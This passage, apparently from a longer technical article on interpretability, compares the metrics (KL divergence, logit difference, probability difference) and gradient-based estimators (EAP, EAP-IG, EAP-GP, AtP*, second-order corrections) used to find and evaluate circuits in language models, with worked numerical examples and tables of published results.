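KL divergence covers the whole output, so it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. It weights a change in a token's logit by its clean probability, so changes to likely but irrelevant tokens can outweigh a change to an unlikely wrong answer.

On the clean prompt, "Mary" has a probability of 0.49 and "John" 0.014. Suppose "the" has 0.2. A patch that adds 1 to the logit of "John" produces a KL divergence of 0.010, and one that adds 1 to the logit of "the" produces 0.095. A researcher studying the choice between the names would want the first patch to count and the second to score zero. The logit difference does this, but KL divergence scores the second patch almost ten times higher than the first.

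Heimersheim and Nanda accept KL divergence as a good metric for comparing complete outputs but note that it tracks "lots of variation we may not care about". Using a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean prompt in fewer ways reduces the problem.

### Judging a circuit by the metric that found it

Researchers often use the same metric to find a circuit and to test it. *Beyond Patching* counts this as a strength of KL because searching with KL "optimizes directly for the quantity by which circuits are subsequently judged". This makes sense if the goal is a small circuit that reproduces the model's whole output. It is a weakness if the test is meant to show that the circuit is a good explanation, because the test then can't detect the kinds of differences that the search couldn't detect.

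A search based on logit difference misses component N, and a test based on logit difference still gives the resulting circuit a perfect faithfulness score of 1. With KL, the search may instead wrongly include a component that only affects "the", and the test then gives the circuit a higher score for including it.

*Beyond Patching* avoids the circularity for KL in its experiments. It replaces the activations of the highest-ranked attention heads with corrupted ones and measures how far the task's metric falls, usually a logit or probability difference. This tests the KL version of EAP-IG on a metric it did not optimize. The other gradient methods in the comparison have an advantage because their search and test use the same kind of metric.

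Mueller and colleagues separate two goals that a single faithfulness score combines. They compute faithfulness from logit difference at many circuit sizes and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the area between the curve and 1 measures how far their behavior is from the model's. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 scores better than one with 0.8 on the first measure, but they score the same on the second.

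The second measure penalizes both increases and decreases in logit difference, as Conmy and colleagues wanted, but it does not remove the blind directions, so a circuit without N still has a distance of zero.

Scoring each circuit on both metrics reveals the circularity. Conmy and colleagues did this on a task where a small model has to complete a Python function's documentation with the right variable name.

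| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Heads found by hand, with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Circuit found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The two metrics rank the circuits in the same order, so neither visibly favors circuits found using it. This is a weak test, however, because the circuits differ so much in size. Logit difference can also miss changes in the rest of the output. The circuit in the second row slightly outperforms the model on the task, but its output distribution is measurably different from the model's.

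The fifth row shows that the circuit found by hand, which served as the answer key in the earlier comparison, favors wrong variable names on its own. ACDC's score of 0.982 on this task therefore measures agreement with a circuit that does not reproduce the behavior.

### The same circuits under three metrics

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, comparing pairs of circuits of equal size to see how often a metric gives a better score to the one that behaves less like the model. They measured behavior as the share of new prompts on which a circuit gives the same answer as the model, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, they used the share of valid years. The three metrics were KL divergence, logit difference and *probability difference*, which is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

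To keep search methods out of the comparison, they first made circuits by swapping between one component and 75% of the components in published circuits. For both the metrics and the behavioral test, they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each metric ranked wrongly on four tasks in pretrained language models.

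| Task | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

No metric is best on every task, and which one does best may depend partly on the behavioral test. On Greater-Than, the test is whether the model's year is valid, which is close to what probability difference measures. On the indirect-object task, heavily edited circuits agree with the model about half the time, which suggests that the test compares only the two names. If so, the sign of the logit difference determines the answer. Using a separate behavioral test reduces the circularity, but that test can still resemble one of the metrics.

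The 52.8% for probability difference on Python documentation may be another case of damage that looks like recovery. Even the published circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of prompts, so for many circuits the wrong names probably outweigh the right one and the metric is negative. A circuit that gives almost no probability to any of the names scores higher than that, close to zero.

Geng and colleagues then tested circuits found by four methods, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. On the pretrained models, KL misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. Most of the mistakes were small, losing 1 to 2 percentage points of agreement on average. The replacement method mattered far more than the metric. Computing the metrics with zeros outside the circuit instead raised the error rates to 41.2%, 38.2% and 39.9%.

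The metrics differed more on a second set of tasks, which used small models trained to carry out known algorithms. On these tasks, KL misranked 8.7% of pairs and logit difference misranked 21.7%. Most of the circuits reproduced nearly all of the model's answers, so differences in their scores may largely have reflected confidence beyond the model's. Geng and colleagues always treated a higher logit difference as better, even above the model's value, whereas KL penalizes the excess.

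Metrics can agree and still be wrong, although Heimersheim and Nanda regard agreement as stronger evidence than any single metric. Across the three ways of replacing activations, KL made 4,618 mistakes on discovered circuits in the pretrained models, and both other metrics made the same mistake in 1,354 (29%) of those cases. Checking all three metrics would have revealed a disagreement in the remaining cases, but not which metric was right.

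Geng and colleagues attribute the shared mistakes to the intervention, because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs that its components receive. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that KL had misranked on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some corrections may be due to chance, although each had to hold on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, the smallest level, corrected 60 pairs.

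### When the choice makes little difference

KL and a one-directional metric should agree when the patches being compared move the output mostly along that direction. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may be an example. The study copied weights or activations from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, then measured how closely an internal state matched a direction associated with following instructions.

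For components after that state, they tried both KL divergence and a projection onto an internal direction. They report "qualitatively similar patterns" and chose KL for their main results because these later components act most directly on the next-token distribution. This is evidence that the metric can matter little, but it covers only the later components and relies on a visual comparison of patterns. The comparison also didn't include a logit difference, so it does not show that comparing two answers would have been enough.

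Two metrics that produce different circuits may still be detecting the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 ACDC circuits for one copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed between prompts with rarer and more common words, and also between repeated runs on words of similar frequency. Yet connections found with one group of words also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

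A comparison of metrics therefore needs repeated runs with each metric, to show how much circuits vary when the metric stays the same. It also needs to test whether a circuit found with one metric works as well as one found with the other. The testing method can greatly affect the result, since keeping all outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

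## Can a better estimator make up for a poorly chosen metric?

Exact patching detects component A's effect on KL divergence, which the gradient on the clean run misses, but it is too slow to apply to every edge of a large model. Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that are closer to the exact effect but take little more compute than a gradient.

### How EAP-IG works

EAP uses a single gradient, taken on the clean run. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, borrows the averaging step of integrated gradients:

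1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and save each component u's output from both runs, z(u) and z′(u).
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). If x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the k-th of m blends is x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the model on each blend and backpropagate a loss L, which is either minus the task metric or the KL divergence from the clean output.
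4. Score the edge from component u to component v as

score(u, v) = [z′(u) − z(u)] · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to v's input.

A blend doesn't correspond to any real text. Halfway between "John" and "Sally", for example, the embedding is a mixture of two names.

The last blend is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with one step is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. With KL divergence, the fifth gradient is zero but the other four normally are not, so the method can rank edges by their effect on KL.

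To turn scores into a circuit, they start from the logits and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. They then remove any component with no remaining inputs.

### Component A with five gradients

Suppose the corrupted prompt switches off component A and changes nothing else, and the network is linear as before. The logit of "Mary" is then 2.6, 3.2, 3.8, 4.4 and 5 in the five blends. The slope of its probability at these points is 0.170, 0.114, 0.071, 0.042 and 0.024, which averages 0.084. Multiplying this average by A's contribution of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.252.

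The table shows the size of A's effect on each metric. The midpoint column is explained below.

| Metric | One gradient | EAP-IG, five steps | Five midpoints | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Log-probability | 0.073 | 0.296 | 0.380 | 0.383 |
| Probability | 0.072 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.222 | 0.307 | 0.310 |

EAP-IG recovers most of each effect but still underestimates it. This is because all three curved metrics are steeper near the corrupted prompt, while the five points where EAP-IG computes gradients are, on average, closer to the clean prompt.

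Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, instead place the points in the middle of each interval, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way. The error of this midpoint rule shrinks in proportion to 1/m² rather than 1/m, and the rule needs no extra computation. Li and Subramani's version, with points from 0% to 80%, errs in the other direction and gives 0.409 for KL. Two methods that are both called EAP-IG can therefore give estimates of the same effect that differ by a factor of almost two.

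With KL, the gradient is zero at the clean end, but this does little harm on a single prompt. It shrinks every edge's average by the same factor, so the ranking of edges depends only on the other four points.

### Do the edge scores still add up?

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for the inputs it blends. EAP-IG also blends inputs, but it scores connections deeper in the network, where activations don't usually move in a straight line. A true path integral would multiply each gradient by the activation's movement at that point, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total movement. The two calculations agree if the activation moves at a constant rate or if the gradient stays constant.

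Completeness therefore survives for the edges that leave the embeddings, because the embeddings do move in a straight line. Together, the scores of these edges equal the change in the loss, apart from the error of using a few steps. Edges between later components have no such guarantee. (Adding up every edge in the network would count the same effect repeatedly, since one signal passes through many edges in turn.)

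Using more steps doesn't fix this. Suppose the logit of "Mary" rises slowly at first, following 2 + 3α² instead of 2 + 3α as the blend α goes from 0 to 1. With probability as the metric, EAP-IG's score for A approaches 0.425 as the number of steps grows, but the true effect is still 0.310. With logit difference, the gradient at the logits is constant and the score is exactly 3 on either path.

EAP-IG also moves all components together, so a component's score depends on what the others do, as A's score for probability did in the three-component example. Zhang and Wang argue that such joint scores measure something different from what activation patching measures.

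The joint path can help when components are redundant. Suppose two heads copy the right name and the output depends only on the stronger one. If they are equally strong, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so exact patching gives both a score of zero. EAP-IG weakens both at once and can attribute part of the resulting drop to each.

Marks and colleagues proposed a variant that blends the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so that they move in a straight line. This takes more compute because each layer needs its own set of runs. Hanna and colleagues found that the variant performed about as well as their own version, so the loss of completeness does not seem to matter much for finding circuits.

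### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks, including subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is") and hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"). They measured the faithfulness of circuits with 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 edges when no smaller circuit was faithful.

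Hanna and colleagues used probability difference for tasks with several right answers, because logits have no natural total.

| Task | Metric | Clean and corrupted value | Faithfulness of EAP-IG and EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Logit difference | 3.80 and 0.03 | Both level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Logit difference | 0.88 and −3.22 | Both exceed 0.8 |
| Capital–country | Logit difference | 6.12 and −6.72 | EAP-IG higher by at least 0.2 |
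| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.81 and −0.46 | EAP-IG higher by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Subject–verb agreement | Probability difference | 0.16 and −0.16 | EAP near 0 below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG much higher |
| Hypernymy | Probability difference | 0.21 and −0.07 | EAP-IG much higher |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the circuit needs. Many of the heads it selected had no inputs, and at 100 and 200 edges nothing was left of the circuit after pruning. A circuit can fail even when it includes most of the right components. On the indirect-object task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the components found by hand had a faithfulness of zero.

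Most of EAP-IG's improvement probably came from handling the network's nonlinearity better, since flatness in the metric does not explain where it helped. The gain was large on capital–country, where the metric, logit difference, adds no curvature. Probability difference is closest to its ceiling on Greater-Than, where the gain was small, and far from it on the two tasks with the largest gains. These values are averages, so individual prompts may be closer to the limits.

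The indirect-object result supports the same conclusion. With logit difference, exact patching quickly found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG stayed near 0.6. Since exact patching succeeded, the metric was adequate, and the lower scores came from inaccurate estimates. The gap between exact patching and the gradient methods did not appear with KL.

KL also did well on hypernymy, where EAP-IG-KL found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges and EAP's circuit was only half as faithful. Neither of the circuits based on exact patching did as well as EAP-IG-KL. Hanna and colleagues warn that the KL circuit may have scored high because it omitted important heads that work against the right answer.

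If a method outperforms exact patching, the reason can't be that it estimates exact patching accurately. It may do better because it omits negative heads. Its joint path may also help by detecting redundant components that patching one edge at a time misses. Testing whether the circuit still behaves like the model when both lose the same components could help distinguish these explanations.

### Better circuits without better estimates

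EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the exact effects than EAP's, and any difference in total error was small compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact ones (above 0.8 on every task), but EAP ranked the full set of edges better. EAP-IG was better at identifying the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a circuit.

EAP-IG needs far fewer steps than integrated gradients usually does, and Hanna and colleagues found little improvement beyond three steps. They suggest that this may be because accurate scores are unnecessary, and because clean and corrupted prompts are closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

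They also tested an even simpler baseline that averages just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject–verb agreement. With KL, the clean gradient would always be zero, so the baseline would rank edges exactly as attribution patching from the corrupted run does. For component A, the baseline would give 0.465, an overestimate of 50%.

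In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again outperformed EAP wherever the two clearly differed. Hanna and colleagues tested only 100 examples per task in these models and did not run exact patching, so they could not check whether the gap on the indirect-object task persists.

### A path that avoids flat regions

The gradient can be almost zero along much of a straight path between two prompts. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found this in the first and last fifths of the path for one edge on the indirect-object task. With five steps, EAP-IG takes at least one of its gradients in these regions and two more on their borders.

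Their method builds its path from the clean activations by repeatedly stepping in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's output and the corrupted output. Like EAP-IG, it then averages the gradients at the points along the path and multiplies the average by the change in activation.

The table compares the methods on GPT-2 small at 97.5% sparsity, which leaves about 812 edges.

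| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The indirect-object task used logit difference as its metric, so the flat stretches on that path came from the network rather than the metric. EAP-GP raised faithfulness on this task to about the level at which Hanna and colleagues' exact patching had started to do better, but it took almost five times as long as EAP-IG. On Greater-Than, faithfulness was already close to 100% for all three methods.

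EAP-GP does not satisfy completeness, because its path is curved but its formula multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change. Each step also has a fixed length of 1, so the path may not reach the corrupted activations after five steps.

EAP-GP chooses its path using the squared distance to the corrupted output. This distance also has a flat minimum, because its gradient is zero when the two outputs are equal, and EAP-GP rescales every gradient to the same length. Zhang and colleagues found that faithfulness sometimes fell when they used more than five steps, and they suggest that the method was magnifying unstable gradients near the corrupted end of the path.

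### Gradients without a corrupted prompt

*Beyond Patching*, the November 2026 study that uses EAP-IG-KL, replaces the path with many versions of the same prompt. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), collects the gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights on 100 examples with five paraphrases each. For each layer, SCA finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these gradients, then ranks heads and MLP weights by their share of these directions. It needs no corrupted prompts to rank components.

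The study compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL using the test described earlier, which corrupts the top-ranked attention heads. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, SCA did about as well as the three EAP methods or better, and on four of them it outperformed all three within the first ten heads. On the indirect-object task, SCA's ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's.

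Neither averaging over blended prompts nor switching to KL gave the EAP methods a clear lead over SCA. Simpler uses of SCA's gradients did much worse. Ranking heads by the size of their gradients performed close to random, and ranking them by how consistently their gradients pointed in one direction was often no better.

SCA still depends on the metric, because its gradients start from the same vector g at the logits. If a cause moves the logits only in directions that don't affect the loss, paraphrasing the prompt will not reveal it.

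### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the single gradient and add the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ. The matrix H is usually too large to compute, but they need only its product with δ. One backward pass gives the gradient ∇M(a). A second pass differentiates ∇M(a) · δ to give Hδ, and half the dot product of Hδ with δ is the second-order term. For large patches, they split δ into several equal steps and apply the correction at each one.

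For component A, the corrected estimates are:

| Metric | One gradient | One correction | Five corrected steps | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.073 | −0.181 | −0.371 | −0.383 |
| Probability | −0.072 | −0.174 | −0.306 | −0.310 |
| KL divergence | 0 | +0.107 | +0.298 | +0.310 |

Their reliability score, the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate, indicates which components need correcting. For A it is 1.46 with log-probability, 1.43 with probability, 0 with logit difference and infinite with KL. The score depends on the metric as well as the component, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the network itself is strongly curved.

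The next table gives the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects.

| Model and task | One gradient | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
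| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The first row shows the paper's largest error reduction for a model of this size, 82%. On factual recall, the same model's error fell by only 8%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation.

Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients on one head at a time. Applied this way, the method converges on the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps its factual-recall error was still 40.57% for Gemma-2-2B. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. If the number of steps were the only problem, the error should have been lower with 35. Part of the measured error may have another source, such as a mismatch between the intervention being estimated and the one used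 to check the estimate.

Running integrated gradients separately for each head also takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. A single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. To save time, Zhang and Wang describe computing the product Hδ for all components at once. As described, this would add each component's interactions with the others to its correction, which is the same kind of mixing they point out in EAP-IG. For their circuit benchmark, they scored each edge in isolation.

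The correction can change which heads a researcher finds. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small detects repeated names. Its true effect on the indirect-object task is 0.765, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On the circuit benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, five corrected steps beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures of faithfulness in five of six settings.

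Researchers don't have to correct every component. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only components with a reliability score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

### How much of the curvature comes from the metric?

Zhang and Wang found that the whole path from an MLP neuron to the metric was 2 to 66 times as curved as the neuron's own activation function, depending on the model, and that the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When they corrected the estimates using only the activation function's curvature, the error exceeded 750%.

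They attribute the difference to the downstream network. But their metric was log-probability, so the range of 2 to 66 also includes curvature from the final softmax.

In a separate test, they changed the metric for 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M:

| Metric | Error with one gradient | Error after one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 33.3% | 9.4% |
| Logit difference | 38.9% | 11.8% |
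| Log-probability, probability or cross-entropy | 40.9% | 15.4% |

Most of the error remains when the metric is a raw logit, which adds no curvature, so the error here comes mainly from the network. That includes the activation function as well as the final normalization, because the estimates came from the neurons' inputs.

Zhang and Wang attribute the larger errors in the last row to the softmax. This is doubtful because they also found that the errors for probability and log-probability differed by at most 0.03%. Such close agreement suggests that each patch barely changed the probability, and the softmax is nearly linear over such small changes. The larger errors may instead come from the other tokens' logits, which a raw logit does not include. They could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the uncorrected errors overlap.

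The test therefore provides little evidence about strong components on confident prompts, where the metric matters most. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on attention heads with large effects to separate the two sources of curvature in those cases.

### Saturation and cancellation inside the network

Attention weights can saturate in the same way as output probabilities, so gradients inside the network can be near zero even when a patch would have a large effect. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched query or key (the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores), then multiplying the true change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

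They also found false negatives when a component's effects along different paths nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through later layers by 11%, the estimated total is about zero.

Their remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation. However, taking absolute values removes the sign, and a component whose effects really do cancel can also score highly. Kramár and colleagues deal with such false positives by checking the top-ranked components with exact patching.

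They call the combination of both fixes AtP*. In Pythia-12B, on prompts about cities, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop recovered a few MLP neurons with important effects. In two of the clearest cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancel most of the direct one. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes.

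Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues that addresses a different problem with attention. Attention weights must add up to 1, so reducing the weight on one token increases the weight on other tokens, which may carry the same information. This compensation makes the gradient smaller, so GIM removes the compensation from the backward pass.

On a set of 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, both methods reduced the error for attention heads, but neither helped much with MLP neurons:

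| Method | Error, attention heads | Error, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| Second-order correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

For the five most important heads, GIM's estimates were worse than those from ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The compensation that GIM removes also happens when a researcher patches the real model, so removing it can move the estimate away from the exact effect. Edin and colleagues designed GIM to find faithful circuits, not to approximate the exact effect of patching.

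None of these changes to the backward pass would help with KL divergence on the clean run. AtP* and GIM alter how the gradient passes back through the network, but that gradient is already zero at the logits, where it starts.

### Effects that no estimator can recover

Gradients at other points on the path can reveal an effect that the clean gradient misses, but only if the metric has a nonzero slope somewhere along the path. The table compares three cases in the three-token example, with clean logits of 5, 1 and 0.

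| Metric and component removed | Clean gradient | Five gradients along the path | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence; A, which adds 3 to "Mary" | 0 | 0.222 | 0.310 |
| Accuracy; a component that adds 5 to "Mary" | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Logit difference; N, which adds 3 to both names | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact patching can detect the effect on accuracy, but using more gradients or adding a second derivative can't, because accuracy changes in a single jump. For N, exact patching also fails, because the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the same at every point on the path.

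A better estimator also reproduces the metric's distortions more accurately. With probability as the metric, a perfect estimator would still give head 11.10 the small score that led Zhang and Nanda to miss it. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of low-scoring components to put an upper bound on the size of any missed effects, but that bound applies only to effects on the chosen metric.

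Changing the metric can remove a blind gradient without any extra steps. Cheng and colleagues tried a *directional* KL divergence, which subtracts the divergence from the clean output from the divergence from the corrupted output:

M = KL(p_corrupted ‖ p) − KL(p_clean ‖ p).

The metric rises as the output p moves away from the corrupted distribution and towards the clean one. Its gradient with respect to the logits is (p − p_corrupted) − (p − p_clean), which equals p_clean − p_corrupted. This gradient doesn't depend on p, so for a given pair of prompts the metric is linear in the logits. It is a weighted logit difference over the whole vocabulary.

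If the corrupted prompt removes A, the weights are 0.310 for "Mary", −0.227 for "John" and −0.083 for the third token. One gradient then gives A's exact effect, a fall of 0.931. It also detects N, whose removal lowers the metric by 0.250. But if the corrupted prompt swaps the logits of the two names, the third token's weight is zero and the gradient again fails to detect N.

Cheng and colleagues used this metric to study how adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse or comply with a request. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG found circuits of similar faithfulness with directional KL and with logit difference. The formula suggests why, since directional KL is almost a multiple of the logit difference between two tokens when the clean run puts most of its probability on one and the corrupted run puts most of its probability on the other. Like any linear metric, directional KL depends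 on only one direction in the space of logits for each pair of prompts, so it can still miss some of the ways a patch changes the output.
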